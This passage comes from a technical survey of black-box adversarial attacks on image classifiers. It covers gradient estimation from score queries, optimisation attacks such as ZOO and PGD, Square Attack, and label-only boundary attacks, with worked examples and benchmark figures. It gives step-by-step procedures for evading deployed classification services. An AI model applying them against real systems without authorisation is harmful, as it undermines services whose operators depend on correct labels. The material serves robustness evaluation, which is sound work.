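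expected squared error / ‖w‖² = (d − 1)/m

In the two-feature example with one direction, the squared error should be ‖w‖² = 25. The estimates (−1, −1) and (7, −7) miss w by (−4, 3) and (4, −3) respectively, and both errors have squared length 25. For Gaussian directions, the same calculation gives (d + 1)/m. The error is larger because Gaussian directions also vary in length.

With 16 directions on an MNIST digit, the relative squared error is 783/16, or 49, so the error is seven times as long as the gradient. What matters more to an attacker is the angle between the estimate and the gradient. The cosine of this angle is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The estimate has an expected squared length of ‖w‖²(m + d − 1)/m, and its product with w averages ‖w‖², so

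cosine ≈ √(m / (m + d − 1))

| Directions | Queries | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Inception-v3 (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| 784 | 1,568 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.054 |

On MNIST, central differences take 1,568 queries and would give a cosine of 1 on a linear score. Random directions reach only 0.71 with the same number of queries because they overlap. An attacker can correct for the overlap by treating the slope s along each direction u as an equation, u·g = s, and choosing the shortest g that satisfies all the equations. With m directions and d features, this least-squares estimate has a cosine of about √(m/d), so it is exact once m reaches d. At 16 directions, however, it gives 0.143, while plain averaging gives 0.142. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) prove in *Prior Convictions* that NES and least squares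 perform almost equally well whenever there are far fewer directions than features, and that least squares is the best estimator, in a standard statistical sense, if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

Estimating the length of the gradient takes far fewer queries than estimating its direction. The average of the squared slopes estimates ‖∇f‖² with a relative error of about √(2/m), whatever the number of features. In the example, the slopes are −1 and 7, and the average of their squares is 25, which is exactly ‖w‖². With 25 directions the typical error is 28%, even on Inception-v3, so an evaluator can quickly check whether a score is almost flat around an input. A guarantee of this kind holds only for the list of slopes, although the 2018 paper that introduced the NES attack gives one for the length of the estimated gradient ĝ itself. With 25 directions on Inception-v3,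 ĝ is about 100 times as long as the gradient.

Multiplying the estimate by a positive constant changes neither its cosine nor its signs. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) uses directions of length 1, for which s·u must be multiplied by d to be right on average. It multiplies by m instead, because this nearly minimises its upper bound on the squared error when m is small. With m = 16 directions and d = 784 features, this shrinks the estimate by a factor of 49. On a linear score the squared error is then still 98% of ‖w‖², barely less than if the gradient were guessed to be zero, but the direction is as useful as before. Scale matters only if the attack takes steps proportional to the estimate. In such an attack, the formula printed in Liu and Chen's *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning* would halve the estimate, because it divides a one-sided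 difference by twice the step.

### Why weak estimates still make progress

For a linear score, the dot product of a single-direction estimate and the true gradient is s(u·w) = s², which is never negative. So moving against the estimate never raises the score, even if some features move the wrong way. For example, if the estimate is (−1, −1), the attacker moves along (1, 1). This raises the first feature, which has a positive weight, but the score still falls by 1 for every unit moved.

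The errors in separate steps point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the components along the gradient add up. If an attacker takes 50 steps on a linear score, each proportional to an estimate from 16 new directions, the total movement is the same as one step based on 800 directions. For an MNIST digit, its cosine with the true gradient is 0.71. On a nonlinear score, spreading the queries over many steps also helps because each new batch measures the gradient at the current input. Tu and colleagues use only one direction per step until they find an adversarial example, then use more to make the change to the input smaller.

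Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker usually uses only the signs of the estimated gradient. If all 784 weights have the same magnitude, an estimate from 16 random directions, which takes 32 queries, gets each sign right about 56% of the time. A step using these signs lowers the score about 11% as much as a step using the true signs. The same 32 queries could instead measure the exact slopes of 16 features, but moving only those features by the same amount lowers the score just 2% as much. Under an l2 budget the two methods are about equally good, so random directions have the greatest advantage when the best attack has to move every feature.

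In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues measured how many of the gradient's signs must be correct for a single gradient-sign step to fool a classifier. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs to their true values and the rest at random, then took a step of 0.05. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. On Inception-v3, a single NES estimate from 25 directions would get only 50.4% of the signs right with equal weights, which is why the attack needs hundreds of steps.

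### Choosing the difference step

If the step h is too small, rounding hides the change in the score. Suppose the service in the two-feature example rounds scores to three decimals. With h = 0.0001, the true scores for the first feature are 3.0003 and 2.9997, but the service returns 3.000 both times, so the estimated slope is zero. With h = 0.1, the estimate is exact. A larger step reduces the effect of rounding, and it adds no error from curvature because the score is linear.

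On a curved score there is a best step between the two extremes. If rounding changes each score by at most r, and the third derivative along the direction is at most T, the error of a central difference is at most

r/h + T·h²/6

This error bound is smallest at h = (3r/T)^(1/3). With scores rounded to three decimals, r is 0.0005. If T = 6, the best step is 0.063 and the error is at most 0.012. The bound rises to 5 for a step of 0.0001 and to 1 for a step of 1. An attacker does not know T but can repeat a few measurements with half the step. If the estimated slopes hardly change, neither rounding nor curvature is adding much error.

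The effect of a given h depends on the estimator. Chen and colleagues use 0.0001 for one feature at a time. An SPSA direction with h = 0.0001 moves every feature by that amount, so the score typically changes by about √d times as much and rounding matters less. If directions have length 1, each feature moves by only about h/√d. Tu and colleagues set their step to 1/d, which is reasonable for MNIST. Over the full Inception-v3 input, that step would move each pixel by about seven billionths, which is too small a change to a mid-grey pixel for ordinary 32-bit numbers to represent.

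The input format also limits gradient estimation. A service that accepts only 8-bit images rounds every pixel to a whole grey level, so most of the changes in a NES query with σ = 0.001 would disappear. Rounding does not alter the changes in an SPSA query if the step is exactly one grey level.

Pixels that are already black or white cause a smaller problem. If the attacker clips queries to the 0-to-1 range, a black pixel changes in only one of the two queries, so its estimated slope is half what it should be. The sign is still right on average, so this has little effect on sign steps, but it can noticeably skew the direction of l2 attacks on MNIST.

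### The gradient of a smoothed score

The NES derivation shows that, for any σ, the average of the estimate exactly equals the gradient of J, the score averaged over the Gaussian cloud. Liu and Chen state the equivalent for directions of length 1, where the score is averaged over a ball whose radius is the difference step. Using more directions reduces the random error, but only a smaller step brings the gradient of J closer to the gradient of f. SPSA smooths the score slightly differently. Its expected value for feature i is the average slope along the edges of a small cube around x that run parallel to that feature's axis.

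Take a score with one feature and a fine ripple:

f(x) = 3x + 0.05·sin(200x)

Suppose a classifier's score is 3x + 0.05·sin(200x), a steady trend plus a small ripple. Its slope is 3 + 10·cos(200x), which swings between −7 and 13. Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple by exp(−(200σ)²/2). With σ = 0.001 this factor is 0.98, so the estimated slope follows the ripple and has the opposite sign to the trend at many inputs. With σ = 0.02 the factor is 0.0003 and the estimate is almost exactly 3. Over a perturbation budget of 0.1, the trend changes the score by 0.3 and the ripple changes it by at most 0.1, so this smoothed slope is more useful to an attacker than the true slope. Smoothing can get a gradient estimate past some kinds of gradient masking in the same way. If σ is too large, however, smoothing can average away a narrow region of misclassified inputs.

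### Measuring fewer unknowns

The error formula depends on d, so an attacker can save queries by estimating fewer slopes. Bhagoji and colleagues divide the features at random into groups of k. They shift all the features in a group together, measure the slope, and assign 1/k of it to each feature. With groups of 8, estimating the gradient for an MNIST digit takes 196 queries instead of 1,568.

However, positive and negative weights in a group cancel. Putting both features of the example in one group gives (−0.5, −0.5), half the earlier estimate for the direction (1, 1). If the signs of the weights are unrelated, groups of k give a cosine of about 1/√k, or 0.35 for groups of 8. SPSA reaches 0.33 with the same number of queries, so random grouping barely improves on random directions.

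Bhagoji and colleagues also measure slopes along principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. Measuring along the first k components takes 2k queries. The attacker needs images similar to the training data to compute the components, and the method works well only if most of the gradient lies in those directions. In their experiments, single-step attacks with grouping or principal components took 200 to 800 queries per image.

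Another approach is to search for a low-resolution change to the image and enlarge it. Chen and colleagues optimise a 32 × 32 × 3 change and scale it up to the 299 × 299 × 3 input, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 87. Tu and colleagues enlarge the change with either image resizing or the second half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They train the autoencoder on separate unlabelled images, without querying the target. Their attack, AutoZOOM, needed at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Part of this saving comes from the smaller space and part from replacing single-feature differences with random directions. The autoencoder saved more queries than resizing.

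A smaller space can exclude every successful attack. When Chen and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 assign a photograph of a bagel to a chosen wrong class, the attack failed in the 32 × 32 × 3 space. They moved to a larger space and used the failed attempt to decide which pixels to measure first. If an attack fails in a reduced space, an evaluator should repeat it with more dimensions before drawing any conclusion about the classifier.

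### Using what is already known about the gradient

Least squares is optimal only for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found two regularities that an attacker can use. Along the path of a NES attack on ImageNet images, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tended to have similar gradient entries. When they replaced the gradient in each square tile of pixels with its average, the result still pointed in roughly the original direction, even with large tiles.

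Tiles with sides of t pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of t². When queries are scarce, this raises the cosine of a random-direction estimate by a factor of about t. Tiling also multiplies that cosine by c, the cosine between the tiled gradient and the true one, so it helps when t·c is greater than 1. If neighbouring entries of the gradient were unrelated, c would be about 1/t and tiling would give no gain, as with random grouping.

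Their attack uses both regularities. It is based on bandit optimisation, a framework for problems in which a player learns only the loss of the action actually taken. The attacker keeps a running estimate v of the gradient, at tile resolution, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two candidates, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant.
2. Move the image slightly along each candidate and query the loss, which takes two queries.
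3. Shift v towards the candidate with the higher loss, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image a small step along v, and keep v for the next round.

The difference between the two losses is proportional to the slope along u, so each round adds one ordinary random-direction estimate to v. The new step is to keep the estimates from earlier rounds in v, since they remain useful while the gradient changes slowly.

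The average query counts on Inception-v3 show how many queries each regularity saves. Any wrong label counted as a success, and each attack stopped at 10,000 queries.

| Method | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Bandit, reusing earlier gradients | 1,214 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, reusing earlier gradients and tiling | 703 | 999 |

All three rows cover only the images on which NES succeeded. Without this restriction, the bandit attack that only reuses gradients averages 1,781 queries in the l-infinity norm, slightly more than NES, because it also succeeds on harder images that NES fails on. The reduction in queries depends on how smooth the gradients are across neighbouring pixels and from one step to the next, which can differ between classifiers. If the same tiled attack is run on two models with the same number of queries, the one with smoother gradients may look less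 robust only because the attack suits it better.

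## Building an optimisation-based attack on the estimate

A gradient estimate gives the attacker a direction, but a complete attack also needs an objective to minimise, a step size and a stopping rule. To find the minimal distortion, the attacker minimises the margin and the size of the change together. If the budget is fixed, the objective is the margin alone, and the attacker keeps the change within ε.

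### Penalising the size of the change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change and the margin into one objective. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, it is

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The penalty constant c sets the weight on lowering the margin relative to keeping the change small. Once the input is misclassified, the margin term is zero and the attack only minimises the size of the change.

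In the two-feature example, w = (3, −4) and the score is 3. As long as the score stays positive, the objective is lowest at δ = −c·w/2, where the score is 3 − 12.5c. With c = 0.1, the attack settles at a score of 1.75 and fails, although a misclassified input lies just over 0.6 away. When c is 0.24 or more, the lowest point is the exact l2 solution, (−0.36, 0.48). A much larger c wastes steps. With c = 10 and plain gradient steps of 0.01, the second step overshoots to a change of length 0.99, and the size penalty takes another 24 steps to reduce it to 0.61.

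On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes. They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best over all values of c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

The ZOO attack of Chen and colleagues minimises the same objective using estimated gradients. It computes the margin from log-probabilities, so it needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

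1. Set c to 0.01 and start from the unmodified image.
2. Pick 128 features at random and estimate the slope of the objective along each, using two queries per feature.
3. Move each of these features by an Adam step or a Newton step.
4. Bring pixel values outside the 0-to-1 range back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the iterations run out or the objective stops falling for 100 iterations. Keep the smallest change that produced a wrong label.
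6. Raise c after a failure or lower it after a success, and start again, for up to nine values of c.

The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of each feature's slope and squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This keeps the steps similar in size whether the slopes are large or small. A Newton step divides the slope by the curvature, which ZOO estimates from the same two queries and one more at the current input.

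Adam did better than Newton in most of the tests. On CIFAR-10, its average l2 change was 0.200, against 0.236 for Newton. Rounding may be part of the reason. The curvature formula divides by h², and h is 0.0001, so 32-bit rounding of a score near 10 can shift the estimated curvature by up to 190, far more than the size penalty's curvature of 2.

Carlini and Wagner keep pixels in range by writing each pixel value x as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimising w. The slope with respect to w is then 2x(1 − x) times the slope with respect to x. That factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but 0.002 for a pixel at 0.001. Chen and colleagues found that this made the estimated slopes vanish on MNIST, so they used the clipping in step 4 for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are near the limits, the tanh version converged faster.

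ZOO almost matched the white-box attack on small images. It succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image when any wrong label counted, and its average change to an MNIST image was 1.50, against 1.48 for the white-box attack. But it needed a very large number of queries. With 3,000 iterations of 256 queries, one value of c can take 768,000 queries on an MNIST digit. On Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues fixed c at 10 to avoid searching for a value and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. ZOO then succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's.

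The penalised form suits the l2 norm better than l-infinity. An l-infinity penalty acts only on the largest entry of δ, and Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillates as the largest entry keeps changing. Their solution penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success. Using a fixed budget instead of a penalty avoids the problem.

### Lowering the margin within a budget

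The constrained attack is projected gradient descent with an estimated gradient:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Draw m random directions and estimate the gradient of the margin with 2m queries.
3. Move every feature by α against the sign of its entry in the estimate.
4. Return the input to the budget and to the allowed pixel range.
5. Query the new input. Stop if its margin is below zero. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the queries run out.

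The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues follows this pattern, but raises the probability of a chosen wrong class instead of lowering the margin. The SPSA attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) takes steps proportional to the averaged estimate instead of using its signs. The bandit attack also follows the pattern, but uses one direction per step and carries its estimate over between steps.

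In the two-feature example, suppose the budget is 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and there are no pixel limits. Central differences give the exact gradient, (3, −4), so each step lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.7.

| Step | Input | Score | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.9, 1.1) | 2.3 | 6 |
| 2 | (1.8, 1.2) | 1.6 | 11 |
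| 3 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.9 | 16 |
| 4 | (1.6, 1.4) | 0.2 | 21 |
| 5 | (1.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 26 |

Each step takes four queries for the gradient and one to check the result. One-sided differences would need 16 queries in total, because each check also serves as the baseline for the next gradient estimate.

The attack ends with a change of 0.5, although the minimal distortion is 0.43. Bisecting between the last two inputs reduces the change to 0.431 with four more queries. Reaching 0.43 directly in steps of 0.01 would take 43 steps and 216 queries.

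Taking the signs of noisy estimates before averaging them can discard useful information. In this example, the two possible single-direction SPSA estimates, (−1, −1) and (7, −7), have opposite signs for the first feature, so moves along that feature cancel out if the attacker takes signs at every step. Averaging the estimates first gives the correct sign for both features. Momentum, which Ilyas and colleagues add to the NES attack, has a similar effect because it averages estimates over successive steps.

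### Margin or cross-entropy

Many attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, instead of lowering the margin. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, show from its gradient why this can fail:

∇ₓ(−log p_y) = −(1 − p_y)·∇f_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k·∇f_k

When the classifier is nearly certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

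Multiplying w and b by ten in the example raises the starting score to 30. At that score a 32-bit probability rounds to exactly 1, so the cross-entropy is zero there and at every nearby input. A black-box attack on the cross-entropy therefore estimates every slope as zero and never moves. An attack on the margin, computed from log-probabilities, still crosses the boundary at the fifth step.

Croce and Hein found the same failure in a white-box test of a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the computed gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no labels, gave a much more accurate measurement. Across 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, the PGD variant that most often did best reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin.

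In a penalised attack, a fading gradient also makes the constant c impossible to set well. For an objective whose gradient follows a probability, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore about 500,000 times too large near the boundary. They also compared seven objectives on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes. Attacks using the margin between scores succeeded every time, while those using the same margin computed from probabilities without logarithms succeeded in only 44% of cases. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends using scores in the penalised attack, because they vary roughly linearly with the input.

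An attack that uses cross-entropy does not always stall. If it is aimed at class t, it can minimise −log p_t. When the classifier is confident in y, the gradient of this loss does not vanish but is close to ∇f_y − ∇f_t, the gradient of the gap between the two scores.

With many classes, cross-entropy, which takes all the rival classes into account, can even be the better choice for a targeted attack. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found that a targeted margin objective wasted queries on ImageNet. They suspect that the highest-scoring rival class kept changing, so that successive changes to the image cancelled each other out.

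Croce and Hein propose a third objective, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it needs at least three classes. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change it. Attacks using the plain margin left individual models with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never with more than 5 points less.

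An attacker can compute DLR from log-probabilities. This could matter for defences such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which aims to disrupt score-based attacks by randomly rescaling the scores. If the same random factor multiplies every score in an answer, it cancels out of the DLR ratio.

### Step size, stopping and restarts

A fixed step size can be too large to settle near a maximum of the loss or too small to cross the region the budget allows. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps improved the objective or if the best value has stopped improving, then returns to the best input found so far. The rule uses only values of the objective, so a black-box attacker can apply it too, although noisy estimates will make some good step sizes look bad.

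The stopping rule should match the quantity being measured. An attack can stop at the first wrong label when measuring robust accuracy, but it has to continue and shrink the change to the input when measuring minimal distortion. Chen and colleagues found that Adam's running averages kept pushing the margin down after the first success, so they reset the averages at that point. On one difficult ImageNet image, this reduced the size of the final change from 3.48 to 3.43.

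Software limits can also end a search early. The Carlini–Wagner attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, stops when c passes an upper bound or the iterations run out. An evaluator should check whether a failed attack hit one of these limits before counting the input as robust.

The attacker should use a final query to confirm that the classifier still mislabels the image in the form it will be submitted, because rounding to 256 grey levels can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time.

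Restarts help when the result depends on the starting point. If one run succeeds on an image with a probability of 10%, at least one of 50 independent runs succeeds with a probability of 99.5%. The 50 runs use up to 50 times as many queries, so a reported query count should include the failed runs.

### Random search without a gradient

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. It changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the margin falls. The l-infinity version works as follows:

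1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding +ε or −ε at random to each colour channel of each stripe.
2. Choose a random position for a square. The side length follows a schedule that shrinks over time.
3. Inside the square, replace the existing change with +ε or −ε, using one random sign per colour channel, and clip the pixels to the allowed range.
4. Query the image. Keep the new square if the margin is lower, and otherwise restore the old values.
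5. Stop when the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

On ImageNet, each square covers 5% of the image at first, and this share halves eight times over 10,000 queries. For an image 224 pixels wide, the square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. Nearly every pixel is always changed by the full amount the budget allows, so the attack never uses queries on small steps. The l2 version keeps the l2 length of the perturbation at ε by erasing the change in one window and using the freed budget in another.

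The two-feature example has four corners at a budget of 0.5, with scores of 6.5, 3.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The search starts at a random corner and gives one random feature a random sign at each query. It finds the misclassified corner after 4.5 queries on average, compared with the 26 queries the gradient attack took.

The advantage disappears when there are many features with unrelated signs. The earlier linear classifier has 784 weights of ±0.05 and a score of 3. With a budget of 0.1, changing one pixel at a time from a random corner takes about 2,300 queries, while 785 queries are enough to recover the weights exactly.

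Squares help because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. If all the gradient entries in a 50 by 50 square are equal, one shared sign changes a linear score about 50 times as much as independent random signs typically do. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, with a budget of 0.05:

| Pixels changed together | Signs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
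| Scattered at random | independent | 401 |
| Scattered at random | one per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | independent | 153 |
| Square | one per colour channel | 73 |

Every version succeeded on all the images. The square design suits convolutional networks, whose first layers apply small square filters across the image. Squares should have no such advantage on a classifier whose gradient changes sign from pixel to pixel.

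Random search is the better choice when local slopes are misleading or too small to measure. One example is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for the l-infinity norm. Under an l2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced its accuracy to 36.0% and the bandit attack reduced it to 32.4%, but a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 2.4%. Under the l-infinity budget of 0.3, 50 runs of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries each reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%.

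This makes random search a useful check even for an evaluator who has the weights. Croce and Hein include a 5,000-query run of it in AutoAttack, their set of four complementary attacks. Random search still needs scores that respond to the changes, so it cannot progress if the service rounds its probabilities so coarsely that no square alters the returned scores.

### Results from 2017 to 2019

The published results on Inception-v3 show how quickly the number of queries fell. "Any" means every wrong label counted as a success, and "chosen" means the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

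| Attack | Norm | Label | Query limit | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | l2 | any | 384,000 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES | l-infinity | chosen | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| NES, later test | l-infinity | any | 10,000 | 77.8% | mean 1,735 |
| Bandit with tiling | l-infinity | any | 10,000 | 95.4% | mean 1,117 |
| Bandit with tiling, rerun | l-infinity | any | 10,000 | 96.6% | mean 957 |
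| Square Attack | l-infinity | any | 10,000 | 99.7% | mean 197 |
| Square Attack | l-infinity | chosen | 100,000 | 100% | median 2,859 |

The later NES result and the first bandit result come from *Prior Convictions*, where Ilyas and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same task. The means and medians cover successful attacks only. ZOO had no fixed perturbation budget and tried to make the perturbation small, so its less efficient estimator explains only part of its higher query count.

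Andriushchenko and colleagues reran the bandit attack after finding a bug in its code. The code had selected correctly classified images without first standardising the pixel values as the networks required, so it tested the wrong images. On another network, VGG-16, fixing this reduced the failure rate from the published 8.4% to 2.0%. An error in choosing the test images can thus affect the measured failure rate as much as the choice of attack does.

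Averaging query counts over only the successful attacks can also reverse a ranking. In the l2 norm on Inception-v3, SimBA, which tries one preset direction at a time, averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

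Under an l2 budget and a limit of 60,000 queries, Square Attack failed to reach the chosen label on 33.5% of images, while the bandit attack failed on 24.5%.

### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, improve on Square Attack in the l2 norm by moving along the decision boundary. The K means that the attack can push the correct label out of the classifier's top K predictions, and K = 1 is ordinary misclassification. The attack has three stages:

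1. Estimate the gradient from smooth, low-frequency noise and step along it until the label changes. Then bisect back towards the original image to find a point on the boundary.
2. Estimate the gradient at that point from the scores.
3. Use this gradient to search along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original image. Repeat from stage 2 until the queries run out.

Unlike a label-only attack, GSBA^K can weight each noise sample by how far it moves the scores and can use the scores to find a good starting point. The results below are success rates on ResNet-50 for K = 1.

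| Label | l2 budget | Queries | Square Attack | GSBA^K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 1,000 | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| Any | 1 | 30,000 | 76.1% | 87.9% |
| Any | 4 | 1,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Any | 4 | 30,000 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Chosen | 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| Chosen | 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

GSBA^K and Square Attack perform about equally at 1,000 queries when any wrong label counts as success. GSBA^K is clearly better when the perturbation budget is small and more queries are allowed, and when the attack must produce a chosen label. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because Reza and colleagues ran Square Attack with its default settings, while Andriushchenko and colleagues used smaller squares for chosen labels. The comparison does not cover l-infinity budgets, where Square Attack is strongest.

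Other recent work still uses Square Attack as the baseline. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) searches over similar squares with a group of candidate solutions instead of one. In its ImageNet test, where any wrong label counted as success, this method had a failure rate of 1.2% on the hardest of three networks, compared with 0.3% for Square Attack. It used 227 queries on average, while Square Attack used 197.

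*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) optimises a smoothed objective and reports much smaller changes than Square Attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images from each dataset, while the smoothing method did the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square Attack uses its whole distortion budget by design, so its larger changes don't show that it is a weak attack. Comparing minimal distortions would require rerunning Square Attack at smaller budgets.

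*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) keeps the constrained formulation. It defines a score-based attack as one that lowers the margin until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

A newer approach searches the internal representation of an image generator instead of the pixels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. In a toy problem with three Gaussian classes, NES with 8 queries per step fooled the classifier in only 10% of 100 runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. Two guided methods, ATG and TSG, succeeded in 100% and 49% of runs. A small change in a generator's representation can change the pixels a lot, so an evaluator measuring robust accuracy at a stated ε still has to check that the final image is within ε of the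 original.

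## Testing with predicted labels only

When a service returns only labels, an attacker cannot measure how each change to an input affects the margin. Labels change only at the decision boundary, so label-only attacks first find the boundary and then take measurements there.

### Locating a linear boundary

If a classifier labels one input correctly and gives another input a different label, the predicted label changes somewhere on the straight line between them. Bisection finds a point where it changes, and twenty queries narrow the location to about a millionth of the line's length.

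A linear boundary in d dimensions is a hyperplane, and d suitable points determine it, just as two points determine a line in the plane. Finding each point by bisection takes 20 queries, so a classifier of 784-pixel MNIST digits takes 15,680, about 20 times the 785 needed to recover it from its scores. The difference isn't due to bisection, because each answer from a two-class model carries only one bit, and fixing 784 numbers to 20 bits each takes 15,680 bits.

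In the two-feature example, w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (2, 1). The label changes when the first feature falls by 1 or the second rises by 0.75, so the signed distances are t₁ = −1 and t₂ = 0.75. Each weight is proportional to 1/tᵢ, so the attacker learns the direction of w, (3, −4), but not its length. The minimal distortion does not depend on that length. It is 1/√(Σ 1/tᵢ²) = 0.6 in the l2 norm and 1/Σ(1/|tᵢ|) = 0.43 in the l-infinity norm. On a real image, changing one pixel within the 0-to-1 range rarely changes the label, so the attacker bisects along lines towards other images.

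The l-infinity norm allows a shortcut because the best attack needs only the signs of the weights. The attacker starts just beside the boundary, changes one pixel at a time and sees from the label which way that pixel pushes the score. The whole attack takes 824 queries, hardly more than with scores. These consist of a bisection to reach the boundary, 784 single-pixel queries and a final bisection along the resulting direction. If no pixel reaches its limit, the result is the exact minimal distortion, apart from errors on weights too small to matter.

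In 2005, Lowd and Meek posed the general problem of finding, with few queries, a nearly minimal change that gets the wanted label. They solved it for linear classifiers by reverse-engineering the boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson et al., 2010) extended the result to any classifier that splits the input space into two regions, one of which is convex, such as an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the dimension and the required precision. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) stresses that the attacker never has to estimate the whole boundary.

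If the region with the correct label is convex, searching along each feature separately gives the exact l1 minimal distortion. Let r be the shortest distance to a label change along any single feature, up or down. The 2d points at distance r along the features all lie in the region or on its edge. By convexity, so does everything between them, which is the l1 ball of radius r. The l1 minimal distortion is therefore r, which is 0.75 in the example. Unlike a failed attack, this search proves that no smaller change alters the label. In the l-infinity norm, the same argument would require checking 2^d corners. Neural networks generally do not have convex class regions, so for them the search gives only an upper bound.

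### Following a curved boundary

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, needs no assumption about the shape of the decision boundary. It starts from a misclassified input and tries random moves that bring that input closer to the original image. It keeps a move if the classifier still mislabels the input and otherwise discards it, which uses a query without making progress.

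Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer to estimate which way the boundary faces. Their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, works as follows:

1. Blend the image with more and more random noise until the label changes. To produce a chosen label, start from an image of that class.
2. Bisect between this input and the original, and stop just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
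3. Query random neighbours a very short distance away. Give each neighbour +1 if the classifier errs and −1 if it does not, and subtract the average of these values. Multiply each neighbour's direction by its value and average the results.
4. Step in the estimated direction. In round t, start with a step equal to the distance from the original divided by √t, and halve it until the classifier errs at the new input. For the l-infinity norm, use only the signs of the estimate.
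5. Return to step 2.

The first round uses 100 neighbours and round t uses 100√t. For an MNIST digit, each bisection takes 15 queries in the l2 norm and 20 in the l-infinity norm.

Suppose the attack on the two-feature classifier starts at (0, 1). Bisection towards (2, 1) finds the boundary at (1, 1), a distance of 1 from the original. With a perfect estimate of the boundary's direction, one round cuts the distance to 0.67 and a second cuts it to 0.62, compared with the minimum of 0.6.

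The estimate in step 3 works because, on a flat boundary, a neighbour's label depends only on which side of the hyperplane it lies. Multiplying each direction by its +1 or −1 makes every one of them point into the misclassified side. Their components along w add up, while the components parallel to the boundary average to zero. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give an approximation for the quality of the estimate. For n Gaussian directions and exact labels it becomes

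cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1) / (0.64·n))

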